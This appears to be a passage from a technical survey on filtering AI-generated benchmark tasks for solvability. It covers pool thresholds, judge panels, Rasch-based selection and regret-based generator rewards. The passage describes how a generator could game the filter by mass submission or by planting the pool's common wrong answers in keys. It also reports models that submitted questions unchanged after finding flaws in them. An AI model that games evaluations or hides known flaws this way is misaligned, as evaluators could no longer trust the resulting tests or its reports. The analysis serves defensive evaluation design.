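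Most of the work of using a constraint solver comes at the start. For the Odoo tasks, ten business-software practitioners spent about 40 hours in total on interviews and review, or eight minutes per task, not counting the engineers' work. Generating all 300 tasks then took about 11 minutes. The method suits only work with rules that an expert can write down and results that show up in a database, so it could not certify a task that depends on negotiation or persuasion.

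### People solve the task

Human solvers avoid the problem of hidden information if they see only what the target will see. For example, ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles released in 2025, includes only puzzles that at least two test-takers solved within two attempts. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

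If two people solve a puzzle, that is strong evidence that it contains enough information to be solved. Each cell can have any of ten colours, so even a three-by-three grid has a billion possible answers, and two people would hardly ever both guess the correct one. In a multiple-choice test with four options, about two in every eight people would succeed by guessing.

The rule says less about how easy a puzzle is, because that depends on how many people attempted it. If each person has a chance *s* of solving a puzzle and *n* people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

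1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ − *n* × *s* × (1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻¹.

A puzzle that one person in five can solve would meet the requirement of at least two solvers about 10% of the time with three test-takers and 62% of the time with ten. Such a puzzle is solvable, but most people would fail it. Comparing a model with an ordinary person therefore requires knowing what share of test-takers solved each puzzle, not only that two did.

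A human pool excludes tasks its members cannot solve in the time available. Few volunteers would find the ten-digit solution to the equation with *u* and *v*, although three models in the toy pool did. Specialist questions need a pool of specialists, and tasks that involve reading thousands of pages are impractical for any human pool. The rule would therefore remove many tasks at which models outperform people. That suits a test of abilities that people have and models lack, as ARC-AGI-2 was meant to be, but not a general test of the most capable models.

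People are useful as solvers because their mistakes differ from those of models. They don't use a tokenizer, and they are unlikely to repeat an arithmetic slip that is typical of one model family. But they may still make some of the same mistakes. If ten people were asked how many whole numbers lie between 3 and 17, two might well answer 15, which would be enough to admit the question with 15 as its incorrect key.

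Human solvers are also slow and expensive. In an adaptive evaluation, task generation would have to pause for each new round of human testing to determine which tasks counted. Human review of the kind that Guo and colleagues used is quicker, but a reviewer usually has more information about the task than the solver will.

### Other models solve the task

A pool of independent models combines some advantages of the other methods. The models attempt the task with only the information available to the target, as human test-takers do, but like the author, they are cheap enough to use between rounds. A consistent error by the author passes only if other models make it too.

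Suppose the remainder problem with the wrong key passes a check only if two answers match that key. With the probabilities from the earlier illustration, two attempts by the author would both match with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and one attempt each by two other models would both match with probability 0.1² = 0.01. The second figure assumes that the other models' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful if the models come from the same family or had similar training.

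On one question in SKATE, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were right every time, while the other four models scored 5%. The two successful models come from different developers, so a habit of one model family is unlikely to explain the result. If the rule required two solvers, a pool with both of these models would admit the question, while a pool of the other four would reject it as if it were broken.

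The main disadvantage is the amount of computing required. A pool of five models with eight attempts each needs 40 attempts per candidate. If only 29% of candidates passed, as with the Odoo tasks, each admitted task would take about 138 attempts. This is manageable for short questions, but for a security task that takes 20 minutes per run, it amounts to 46 hours of computing per admitted task.

### Solving a task or only inspecting it

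It is cheaper to have independent models read the task and judge whether it is valid. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) did this in a tournament of 3,600 rounds between ten models. In each round, one model wrote a question for another, along with its own answer and a procedure for verifying it. Three judge models, from developers with no model in the tournament, reviewed this material, and the opponent received the question only if all three accepted it. The model that wrote the question lost a point for every rejection.

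The judges rejected about 16% of the questions, but the rate varied by author, from 8.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 30.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Answering questions well did not guarantee writing them well, since Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 91.3% of the accepted questions it received. Chen and colleagues found rejected questions with calculations that contradicted the stated answer, and others with code whose output depended on an unspecified version of the programming language. Some models had found a flaw while verifying a question and then submitted the question unchanged.

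A careful reader can find these faults by inspection. A judge can confirm a solution that it could not have found. To check the solution to the equation with *u* and *v*, it only has to multiply and subtract. A judge can also spot ambiguity that solvers overlook. LivingArena instructed judges to reject any question with several reasonable readings that lead to different answers, which should exclude the question about the numbers between 3 and 17.

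But none of the judges had to solve a question without seeing the answer. They were instructed to check that the answer was correct, unique and verifiable, the wording clear, and the expected response of reasonable length, but not that someone without the answer could find it. The secret string would pass these checks, because anyone who has it can confirm its fingerprint with a computer, but a pool of solvers would reject it.

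A judge that reads a plausible derivation may also accept a mistake it would have avoided working alone. Chen and colleagues told the judges to verify each answer independently and to reject a question when in doubt, but they acknowledge that the panel's agreement does not prove an answer correct. They had not yet done a systematic audit with experts or software. A mistake at this stage would persist, because the instructions for marking the opponent's response describe the reference answer as already confirmed.

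Some evidence suggests that the accepted questions reflect more than their authors' peculiarities. Chen and colleagues noted the subject areas in which a model failed during the first two of four games, then looked at new questions in the same areas. When the same author wrote the new questions, the model failed 31.4% of them, compared with 7.1% in areas without an earlier failure. When other authors wrote them, it failed 18.3%, compared with 3.6%. The relative increase was at least as large with other authors, which one author's habits can't easily explain. Differences in difficulty between subjects could account for part of it, though, since models fail more often in mathematics than in the humanities whoever writes the questions.

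Evaluators can combine methods, and it makes sense to start with those that need the fewest resources. A program can run the reference solution, the author can try the task again without its notes, and a small panel can look for ambiguity and missing information. Only the tasks that remain need to go to the pool. However, requiring the author to succeed on its fresh attempt brings back the bias towards the author that appeared in SKATE, so it is safer to treat a failed attempt as a reason to inspect the task more closely. No method in the table below detects a task that the target fails because of the target's own quirk.

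| Method | What success proves | What it misses | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author solves the task without its notes | At least one model can get from the wording to the intended answer | Consistent errors and habits of the author | Few extra attempts, but loses tasks beyond the author's ability | Khan and colleagues |
| Program finds a solution | The formal version of the task has a solution | Errors in the specification, unclear instructions | Expert and engineering time at the start | Rana and Ivanov |
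| Reference solution passes the grader | The grader accepts at least one solution | Information that only the author has | Very low | Guo and colleagues, who added further checks |
| People solve the task | The visible information is enough for some people | Sound tasks that people cannot do in the time available | Recruitment, payment and delay | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Other models solve the task | The visible information is enough for models other than the author | Errors common to the pool and the author, sound tasks beyond the pool's ability | Many attempts per candidate | The toy pool of five models |
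| Other models inspect the task and its answer | The judges found no fault | Tasks that nobody could solve without the answer, errors that the judges overlook | One reading per judge | Chen and colleagues |

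## How the pass thresholds are chosen

Evaluators have to decide how much success to require from the pool before accepting a task. A threshold that is too low lets through broken tasks that a model passed by luck, while one that is too high excludes sound tasks that the pool solves only occasionally.

The rule can be written with four numbers. Each of *M* pool models attempts a task *N* times. A model counts as a solver if it succeeds at least *r* times, and the solvability floor is *k* solvers. A difficulty ceiling adds a fifth number, *c*, the most solvers that a task may have. If *K* models turn out to be solvers, the filter admits the task when

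*k* ≤ *K* ≤ *c*.

The rule applied to the three toy tasks had *M* = 5, *N* = 8, *r* = 2, *k* = 2 and *c* = 4. A rule without a ceiling has *c* = *M*.

### What each number controls

The more attempts a model gets at a task, the more likely evaluators are to notice that it can sometimes solve it. A model with pass rate *p* fails all *N* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed all eight attempts at 83 of 128 tasks. Modified versions of the agent then made 664 further attempts at those 83 tasks and solved seven of them at least once. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a task, because a model that solves it one time in ten will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. For this reason, the study does not attribute the seven successes to the modifications.

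The required number of successes per model, *r*, protects against chance successes, while the required number of solvers, *k*, protects against errors that a single model makes repeatedly. Suppose an answer key contains an error that pool model E makes 80% of the time and no other model ever makes. With four attempts, E matches the key at least twice 97% of the time. Even if *r* were four, E would still qualify as a solver 41% of the time. Requiring a second solver excludes the task because no other model makes the same error.

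However, a high *k* can exclude most of a test. *K-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on 178 real requests for AI agents to do scientific work. By its majority criterion, 22 tasks had no solver and only 6 were solved by all nine models. Requiring at least one solver would therefore have removed 22 tasks, and requiring nine would have removed 172.

A larger pool makes any fixed *k* easier to reach, for broken tasks as well as sound ones, so *k* should usually rise with *M*. A ceiling on the number of solvers removes tasks that are too easy. *ContextBench* (2026), which tests how well coding agents find the relevant parts of a program, dropped tasks that most models solved. It also dropped tasks on which strong and weak models did about equally well, which a ceiling would not always catch.

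All these numbers depend on what the grader counts as a success. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, an attempt passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. About 32% of attempts passed. When the researchers raised the 85% mark to 95%, only 7% did. The ranking of the models changed fairly little, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between the two versions. But an admission rule depends on how often models pass, not how they rank, so the same change could cause many admitted tasks to be rejected.

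### How often luck admits a broken task

In a made-up example, five models attempt each task four times, and all attempts are independent. Some candidate tasks are broken, and an attempt matches their faulty key by luck 5% of the time. Others are hard but sound, and an attempt solves them 20% of the time. There is no ceiling.

The most lenient rule admits a task after any one success. The pool makes 20 attempts in total, so the chance of at least one success is

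- broken task: 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 1 − 0.358 = 0.642
- hard task: 1 − 0.80²⁰ = 1 − 0.012 = 0.988.

This rule admits 99% of the hard tasks but also 64% of the broken ones.

A stricter rule requires two models with two successes each. The calculation has two steps. The chance *q* that one model succeeds at least twice in four attempts is one minus the chances of no success and of exactly one:

*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ − 4*p*(1 − *p*)³

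- broken task: 1 − 0.8145 − 0.1715 = 0.0140
- hard task: 1 − 0.4096 − 0.4096 = 0.1808.

The chance that at least two of the five models do this has the same form:

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ − 5*q*(1 − *q*)⁴

- broken task: 1 − 0.93184 − 0.06625 = 0.00191
- hard task: 1 − 0.36893 − 0.40713 = 0.22394.

The strict rule admits about 0.2% of the broken tasks but rejects 78% of the hard ones. The same method gives the results for other rules.

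| Rule | Attempts per model | Broken tasks admitted | Hard tasks admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one success | 4 | 64% | 99% |
| Two models, one success each | 4 | 23% | 91% |
| One model, two successes | 4 | 6.8% | 63% |
| Two models, two successes each | 4 | 0.19% | 22% |
| Two models, two successes each | 8 | 2.9% | 81% |
| Two models, three successes each | 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

With four attempts, every rule that admits fewer broken tasks also rejects more hard ones. More attempts can reduce both errors. Requiring three successes in eight attempts does better on both than requiring two in four, but takes twice the compute. Doubling the pool to ten models is less clearly an improvement. If the strict rule otherwise stays the same, the share of hard tasks admitted rises to 56%, but the share of broken tasks admitted quadruples to 0.8%.

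The quality of the admitted set also depends on the quality of the generated candidates. Suppose three-quarters of the candidates are broken and the rest are hard but sound. In *FinEvo*, roughly the same share of task lines had no valid task after the first round. About 66% of the tasks admitted under the lenient rule would then be broken, compared with 2.5% under the strict rule.

The 5% figure would be far too low for multiple-choice questions. If the models guess among four options, they match a wrong key 25% of the time, and the strict rule admits 39% of questions with wrong keys. It admits only 22% of hard tasks, so the filter would favour broken tasks. The required success rate has to be well above the guessing rate. SKATE set it at 55% for four-option questions.

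The average pass rate also doesn't show how much the models in the pool differ. A task that model A solves 60% of the time and the other four solve 10% of the time has the same 20% average as the hard task in the example. The strict rule admits it 16% of the time, while a rule that requires two successes from any one model admits it 86% of the time. A rule with *k* = 1 suits evaluators who want to keep tasks that only the best model in the pool can handle, but it no longer protects against one model's habits.

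These figures are also optimistic because they treat the models' errors as independent, which models with similar training may violate.

The time and compute each attempt takes often determine how strict a rule can be without losing most hard tasks. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts et al., 2026) reports that a single attempt at a software-engineering task can take tens of minutes. In their work on training data, Wolf and colleagues replace most attempts with a small predictor that estimates the solver's pass rate from a language model's internal activity. An evaluator could use such a predictor to discard hopeless candidates before the pool attempts them, but a predicted success is not evidence that anyone can solve the task.

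### A generator that can keep trying

An error rate of 0.2% matters when a generator can submit as many tasks as it likes. If each broken task has a 0.00191 chance of passing, the generator needs to submit about 520 of them (1/0.00191) on average to get one through. There is a 17% chance that at least one of 100 broken tasks passes, and an 85% chance that at least one of 1,000 does. Under the lenient rule, the generator would need to submit fewer than two broken tasks on average.

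The search takes a lot of compute, because 520 submissions require more than 10,000 pool attempts, but the evaluators usually supply that compute, not the generator. A generator with access to the pool's results may also need far fewer submissions than calculated, because it could learn which wrong answers the pool models tend to give and put them in its answer keys, which would raise the 5% rate.

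The simplest defence is to limit submissions. With the strict rule and a limit of 50 tasks per round, a generator that submits only broken tasks has about a 9% chance of getting any of them admitted. The number of times a generator can resubmit the same task should also be limited, since each try is another chance to pass by luck. The limit can still allow several tries. If a generator can submit the same task up to ten times, 92% of hard tasks eventually pass, compared with 1.9% of broken ones. However, ten tries use 200 pool attempts, and a single test with that many attempts per task would estimate the pass rate more precisely.

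Revised tasks are harder to handle, because a revision may fix a real fault. *FinEvo* had accepted 80 of its 110 lines of tasks by the third round of checking and revision. The other 30 took up 185 of the 357 model-written versions, an average of about six each. A limit of three rounds would have kept most of the accepted tasks. The later successes were probably not luck, because a review of the failed attempts guided the revisions. If a generator only changes a few words before resubmitting a task, a later pass may be luck.

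Redrawing a task's random settings until it passes does no harm when the check makes no random errors. Rana and Ivanov had to redraw the settings at least once for 155 of their 300 tasks, but their constraint solver proved that every accepted task had a solution, no matter how many times its settings had been redrawn.

For a pool of models, the closest substitute is a fresh test after admission. The pool attempts each admitted task again, and the evaluators ignore the earlier results. If the new test gives each model eight attempts and again requires two models to succeed twice each, it would remove about 97% of the broken tasks that had passed by luck, but also about 19% of the hard tasks. The generator should not receive the results of this second test or be able to repeat it, because it could then search for tasks that pass both tests.

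A fair comparison between the pool and the target also requires fresh attempts by the pool. In the example, each model solves a hard task 20% of the time. But the tasks that pass the strict rule are those on which the pool happened to do well, so its average success rate in the admission attempts for these tasks is 31%. A target with the same ability would score 20% on them and appear 11 points worse than the pool, a gap that fresh attempts would remove.

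### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) contains the most detailed published comparison of admission rules, though its purpose is to place models on a Rasch scale of ability and difficulty. Its method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, concentrates on tasks that a model passes about half the time, since these give the most information about the model's position on the scale. The method covers four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look suspicious, following precise instructions, and sticking to a correct answer when the user argues for a wrong one.

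For each behaviour, the researchers generated 500 tasks by combining plain requests with up to three random complications, such as a role-playing story or a limit on length. Nine reference models from four families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, each attempted every task 40 times, for a total of 180,000 attempts per behaviour.

The rule keeps a task if at least one of the nine models has a pass rate between 0.20 and 0.80, or 8 to 32 successes in 40 attempts. In the notation above, this resembles *k* = 1, *r* = 8 and *N* = 40, except that the upper limit applies to a model's pass rate rather than the number of solvers. Wang and colleagues would therefore drop a task that one model always passes and the other eight always fail, even though it has a solver.

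The thresholds are meant to ensure that each task's difficulty is estimated precisely. In the Rasch model, *N* attempts with pass rate *p* contribute *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) units of information about a task's difficulty, and the standard error of the estimated difficulty is one divided by the square root of the total. A model that always passes or always fails contributes no information. A model at the edge of the window contributes 40 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 6.4 units, which is enough by itself to bring the standard error down to about 0.40, so any task that meets the rule has at least this precision.

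An average over the panel gives no such guarantee. If eight models always pass a task and one always fails, the average pass rate is a moderate-looking 0.89, but the results show only that the task's difficulty lies somewhere between the failing model's ability and that of the other eight.

Appendix C of the study compares 15 candidate rules. One keeps every task. Five limit the panel's average pass rate, and four limit the estimated difficulty. Two require at least one model's pass rate to fall within a set range, either 0.20–0.80 or 0.30–0.70. The other three use the variation between models or the correlation between a task's results and overall performance. The selection had three stages.

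1. For each behaviour, drop every rule that fails a minimum standard. The standards concern the precision of the estimates, the fit of the Rasch formula to individual tasks, and how well the formula predicts results set aside for checking.
2. Among the remaining rules, keep those that no other rule beats on both the precision of the least certain difficulty estimate and the share of information retained.
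3. Choose the rule that survives for the most behaviours, and settle ties by the average share of information retained.

Only the two rules that require one model to fall inside a window remained candidates for all four behaviours. The wider window was chosen over the narrower one because it retained 93% of the information on average, compared with 82%. It kept 293 tasks on harmful requests, 299 on harmless ones, 183 on precise instructions and 416 on resisting a wrong answer.

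One rejected rule set wide limits on the average pass rate, which for harmful requests admitted a task whose difficulty could not be estimated from the panel's results. Another required an average between 0.40 and 0.60. This left between 30 and 64 tasks for three of the behaviours, and the resulting estimates predicted the held-out results worse than assuming every pass rate is one half.

This procedure is much better than choosing a threshold by intuition, but it supports the numbers 0.20 and 0.80 less firmly than it might appear. The researchers tried only two windows of the kind they chose, and they used the same responses to choose the rule and then to select the tasks. None of the criteria concerns whether a task is broken. A task with a wrong answer key would fall in the middle of the window if one model matched the key half the time by making the same mistake.

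The rule would work very well against passes that are due purely to luck. If attempts are independent and have the success rates from the earlier example, it would admit about 0.6% of the broken tasks and more than 99.9% of the hard ones. It uses 360 attempts per task, compared with 20 in the example.

Wang and colleagues reduced the number of attempts by running them in two stages. Each model first makes 14, and a task is dropped if every model has passed all of its attempts or failed all of them. They chose 14 because a model with a true pass rate of 0.20 fails that many in a row only 4.4% of the time. Each model then makes the other 26 attempts on the remaining tasks. They estimate that this reduces total attempts by 15% on average, by 34% for precise instructions, and by only 4% for resisting a wrong answer, where few tasks are hopeless or trivial for the whole panel.

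When a new model falls outside the panel's range of ability, the method also uses a generator to search for tasks that this model passes about half the time. The panel then attempts these tasks to establish their difficulty. In six such cases, the generator produced 303 tasks, and the researchers dropped 13 because the panel's results were too uniform. This is close to a solvability filter in an adaptive evaluation, but the generator wasn't optimized to make the new model fail, and the filter is meant to work when the generator is.

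### What happens when one model leaves the panel

To see how much the results depended on each reference model, Wang and colleagues removed the nine models one at a time and estimated the task difficulties again from the other eight. The order of the tasks hardly changed, with the lowest rank correlation with the original order between 0.978 and 0.992, depending on the behaviour. They then placed each removed model on the new scale. The largest change in estimated ability was 0.082 units, which would change a 50% chance of success by about two percentage points.

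Individual task difficulties were less stable. The median shift was between 0.08 and 0.12 units, about three times that in simulations with random variation alone. One task in twenty moved by at least 0.34 to 0.52 units, and the largest shifts exceeded 10 units, enough to turn an even chance of success into near-certain success or failure. Wang and colleagues do not identify a cause. A possible cause is that some tasks had only one informative model, and removing it left only uniform passes or failures.

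Wang and colleagues selected the tasks once, using all nine models, and did not repeat the selection after removing one, so a task that qualified only because of the removed model stayed in the set. The test therefore shows how the estimates change for tasks already admitted, but not which tasks a different panel would have admitted.

Changing the pool can affect which tasks are admitted much more than it affects their order of difficulty. In the earlier example, 80% of the hard tasks that pass the strict rule have exactly two solvers, so each would fail if either solver left the pool. If the evaluators still required two solvers, removing one of the five models at random would eliminate about 32% of the admitted hard tasks.

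*DRBENCHER* (2026) generates research questions that combine looking up facts with calculation, then uses a model to filter them for difficulty. When the researchers repeated the filtering with a different model, 78.8% of the questions kept by the original filter also passed, so about a fifth of the original selection depended on which model did the filtering. *DRBENCHER* filtered for difficulty with one model at a time, and a rule that counts how many models in a pool solve a task might be more or less stable. Evaluators could test this by repeating the whole admission procedure with each model left out in turn and reporting how many decisions change.

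### Votes on correctness

A threshold can also apply to opinions about a task. *Proof2Hybrid* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to build AlgGeoTest, a 456-question algebraic geometry test. Each question presents six definitions or propositions with proofs, and the target must identify the two that are correct. The correct passages come from the Stacks project, an online reference work. Language models produced the incorrect ones, called distractors, by changing conditions, formulas or key terms.

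Four models each judged every passage three times, giving 12 verdicts per passage. A passage from the reference work needed at least 8 "correct" verdicts, and a distractor needed between 7 and 10 "incorrect" verdicts. The lower limit for distractors removes altered passages that may still be true, and the upper limit removes errors that are too obvious.

The eight-out-of-twelve threshold counts votes that a passage is correct, so it is less demanding than the same threshold for solving a problem. When models cannot solve a hard problem, their failures count against the task. But Peng and colleagues observed that a model that cannot follow a proof finds no flaw in it and therefore calls it correct, so difficult passages pass the vote almost by default. The 456 questions use 912 correct passages out of an initial 1,100, so at least 83% passed.

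This is an advantage if the text is already reliable, as a well-checked reference work should be. It would be dangerous for tasks from a generator that benefits from mistakes, because errors too subtle for the judges to notice would also pass by default. The filter removes distractors that the judges call correct, so it discards some of the hardest ones, whose inserted errors the judges miss. The test uses only about two distractors per correct passage, although the judges received up to ten.

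Expert mathematicians then checked the result and found that more than 98.75% of the distractors were incorrect but plausible, and that all four distractors met this standard in more than 95% of the questions. This is good evidence about the distractors the vote accepted, but it doesn't show how many sound distractors the vote rejected or give a separate error rate for the passages that were supposed to be correct.

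The two kinds of threshold also combine results differently. Proof2Hybrid adds up all the verdicts, so two models that always say "correct" supply six of the eight votes needed, and the other two need to agree only once each. The *k*-of-*M* rule first applies a success threshold to each model, so a few consistent models can't make up for the others' failures.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

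No threshold is best for every purpose, because admitting a broken task and losing a hard one do different kinds of damage. If *b* is the share of candidates that are broken, the expected cost of a rule per candidate is

*b* × (harm from a broken task) × (chance of admitting it) + (1 − *b*) × (harm from losing a hard task) × (chance of rejecting it).

If half the candidates are broken and each model gets four attempts, the cheapest rule under the earlier made-up success rates depends on the ratio of the two costs.

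| Cost of a broken task, relative to a lost hard task | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Any one success |
| 0.2 to 1.7 | Two models, one success each |
| 1.7 to 6.1 | One model, two successes |
| Above 6.1 | Two models, two successes each |

If three-quarters of the candidates are broken, each boundary falls to a third of its value, and the strict rule is best once keeping a broken task is about twice as bad as losing a hard one. The table accounts only for luck, so it makes the single-solver rule look better than it is. Evaluators who worry about errors typical of one model have a reason to require a second solver even where the single-solver rule comes out best in the table.

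Training data is one case where leniency makes sense, because a broken task mostly wastes some computing. *Endless Terminals* (2026), which generates command-line tasks for training AI agents, keeps a task if OpenAI's o3 model solves it at least once in 16 attempts. If each attempt at a broken task had a 5% chance of passing by luck, this rule would admit 56% of broken tasks. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, it would admit 1.6%. Lucky passes are rare here because the grader checks things like file contents and the results of computations.

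Broken tasks do more harm when a test is meant to attribute failures to a particular cause. *Drift-Bench* (2026) measures how well agents cope with faulty instructions, so it has to exclude tasks that they would fail even with correct instructions. It keeps a task from an existing collection only if at least two of three reference models can solve it with the original instructions, which the paper describes as a balance between ensuring that tasks are solvable and keeping them difficult. With one attempt per model and the success rates from the example, this rule would admit 0.7% of broken tasks and 10% of hard ones. Losing most of the hard tasks is a serious drawback, but it matters less when testing how agents handle faulty instructions than when testing the limits of their ability.

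Hard tasks are the most informative for a target about as strong as the best pool models, and if 78% of them were lost, the target would score near the maximum on the remaining test. It would then be better to run more attempts before relaxing the rule, because a generator rewarded for the target's failures will produce more of whatever broken tasks get through.

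## Rewarding the generator for solvable tasks

Evaluators can build solvability into the generator's reward, so that a task no model in the pool can solve scores zero. If they only filter out unsolvable tasks, the generator is still rewarded for making the target fail, and the pool's attempts at rejected tasks are wasted.

### PAIRED

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced a training method of this kind called PAIRED, in which three programs learn together. In the main experiments, the *generator* builds mazes, the *protagonist* is the player that the researchers want to train, and the *antagonist* is a second player on the generator's side. All three start with random behaviour and repeat four steps.

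1. The generator builds a maze by placing the player, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times, seeing only a small area around them.
3. The system calculates the *regret*, which is the antagonist's return (the reward it collects) minus the protagonist's. To reduce noise, it uses the antagonist's best attempt and the protagonist's average.
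4. The generator and the antagonist adjust to increase the regret, and the protagonist adjusts to reduce it.

Regret is the gap between a player's return and the best possible return. Nobody knows the best possible return in a newly built maze, so the antagonist's return stands in for it.

The table gives the regret for three mazes if an agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. The last column shows the generator's reward under *minimax* training, an older method that sets this reward to minus the protagonist's return.

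| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret | Minimax reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible, with the goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Solved only by the antagonist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A minimax generator's maximum reward is zero, which it can easily get by walling off the goal. If the reward is regret instead, walling off the goal earns no more than building a trivial maze.

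Regret is also highest for the easiest mazes that the protagonist fails. In these experiments, a player that reached the goal after *M* of *T* permitted steps received a reward of 1 − 0.9 × *M*/*T*. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that needs 25 steps gets 0.91, and one that needs 200 steps gets 0.28. If the protagonist fails both mazes, the generator's reward is about three times as large for the shorter one. Once the protagonist has learned to solve short mazes, the generator has to build longer ones, so the difficulty rises gradually.

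Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with minimax training and with random placement of the blocks. They tested the trained players on new layouts, with ten trials for each of five training runs per method. All three methods did well on simple layouts. On a hard layout called Labyrinth, players trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for minimax and none for random placement. On another, called Maze, PAIRED players succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few training runs, but PAIRED was well ahead on all three hard layouts.

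In another experiment, the generator could make any task impossible. The player controlled a simulated hopping robot, and the generator applied forces to its joints. The researchers limited these forces for the first 300 rounds of training. After that, the minimax generator applied such strong forces that the player's reward fell to zero and stayed there, while the PAIRED generator kept the task feasible.

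Rewarding solvability can fail if the generator starts badly. Dennis and colleagues also tried a generator that went through the grid square by square, choosing what to put in each. Its solved mazes had an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the usual generator. They suspect that the random starting behaviour produced mostly impossible mazes, which all earn zero regret, so the generator got no signal for how to improve. A task-writing model whose early questions are all unsolvable would have the same problem.

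### Tasks that suit only the antagonist

Regret depends on the success of a single other player. One success in a maze proves that a path to the goal exists, but one success on a task with a written answer key proves much less. Suppose the generator produces the question about the numbers between 3 and 17, with 15 as the key. If the antagonist answers 15 and the target answers 13, regret is at its maximum of 1, even though 13 is the more usual answer.

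The alliance between generator and antagonist could make this worse. They might settle on a convention, with the generator always putting the goal in the same corner and the antagonist always going there. In training, the protagonist can learn the convention too. Dennis and colleagues prove that if all three programs reach an equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze. But a model under test normally doesn't learn from one task to the next, so the convention would keep producing regret.

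A fixed pool of models from different families could replace the antagonist. The generator's reward would then be a summary of the pool's pass rates minus the target's pass rate. The illustration below uses invented pass rates to compare three summaries: the pool's best, second-best and median pass rates.

| Task | Pool, highest first | Target | Best − target | Second-best − target | Median − target |
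|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret string | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial sum | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers from 3 to 17, one pool model with the author's habit | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same question, two pool models with the habit | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equation with *u* and *v* | 0.75, 0.625, 0.375, 0.125, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Sum with the rare surname | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

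The reward is positive only if enough pool models do better than the target. One is enough if the reward uses the best pass rate, but the second-best requires two and the median of five requires three. This number has the same role as *k* in an admission rule. With the second-best pass rate, the generator can no longer get a reward by exploiting a habit that only one pool model has. The median also protects against a habit that two models share, but it reduces the reward for the equation, a sound task, from 0.5 to 0.125. It also gives no reward for a task that only the two best models can solve, so the generator would drift towards easier tasks. In a pool of five unrelated models, the second-best pass rate seems the better compromise.

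The surname earns the maximum reward under all three summaries, so none of them helps. A strong target makes this problem worse. If the target does better than every pool model on all ordinary tasks, those tasks earn a negative reward, and the generator can earn a positive one only from tasks that depend on the target's quirks.

Dennis and colleagues tried something similar in training. They replaced the antagonist with a group of players and defined regret as the group's highest return minus its average. The resulting players did worse than those from the original method, but better on hard mazes than players from minimax training. The researchers suggest that the generator needs a fixed partner to coordinate with. In a test, however, such coordination is a risk. The experiment also didn't try the second-best or median return.

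### Why training stalls under regret

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that a generator can get stuck on tasks from which the player learns nothing. In its example, a T-shaped maze has the goal at one end of the crossbar, and the player can't see which end is correct. The reward is 1 at the correct end and −1 at the other. A player that guesses averages 0, while one that happened to choose correctly would get 1, so the regret is 1, and training can't reduce it.

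In this example, ordinary mazes give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing for failing, so their regret is at most 0.9. A generator that maximizes regret will therefore choose T-mazes, with the goal on each side half the time, and the player may never practise on the ordinary mazes, where it could still improve.

Beukman and colleagues measure regret against the best possible choice in each maze. PAIRED's antagonist can't see the goal either, but its regret estimate can still reward such a maze. If the antagonist guesses four times, its best attempt succeeds with probability 15/16 and has an average value of 15/16 − 1/16 = 0.875. The protagonist's average is 0, so the estimated regret is 0.875 even though the two players are equally good. Comparing the two players' averages would give zero. For the same reason, an evaluation should not compare the pool's best attempts with the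 target's average.

Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy that works in stages. Once training has settled on the mazes with the highest regret, the method fixes the player's behaviour in the situations that arise there. It then trains on only the remaining mazes and repeats the process. They prove that regret on the earlier mazes stays the same and that the worst regret on the others cannot rise. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, kept learning in experiments where the usual method stalled.

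Stalling is a training problem, since a test doesn't aim to improve the target. But in a test, a generator that looks for the largest gap may also write one kind of task over and over, which would reveal little about the target's other abilities. The T-maze is also a broken task, because it lacks the information needed to solve it. Evaluators could adapt the staged remedy by recording each kind of task that produces a gap, excluding it, and having the generator search among the rest.

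### Rewards for uncertainty and for failure

Several recent systems train a language model on questions written by another copy of the same model. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, reward the generator for mathematics questions that the solver finds moderately difficult. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer serves as the key. If *p* is the share of answers that match this key, the generator earns

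1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. Without the penalty, five matching answers earn 1, three or seven earn 0.6, and ten earn nothing.

In this formula, *p* measures agreement among the solver's own answers, which may all be wrong. If the solver answers the question about the numbers between 3 and 17 with 13 half the time and 15 the other half, the generator earns the full reward for an ambiguous question. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out that the formula captures only how confused the solver is.

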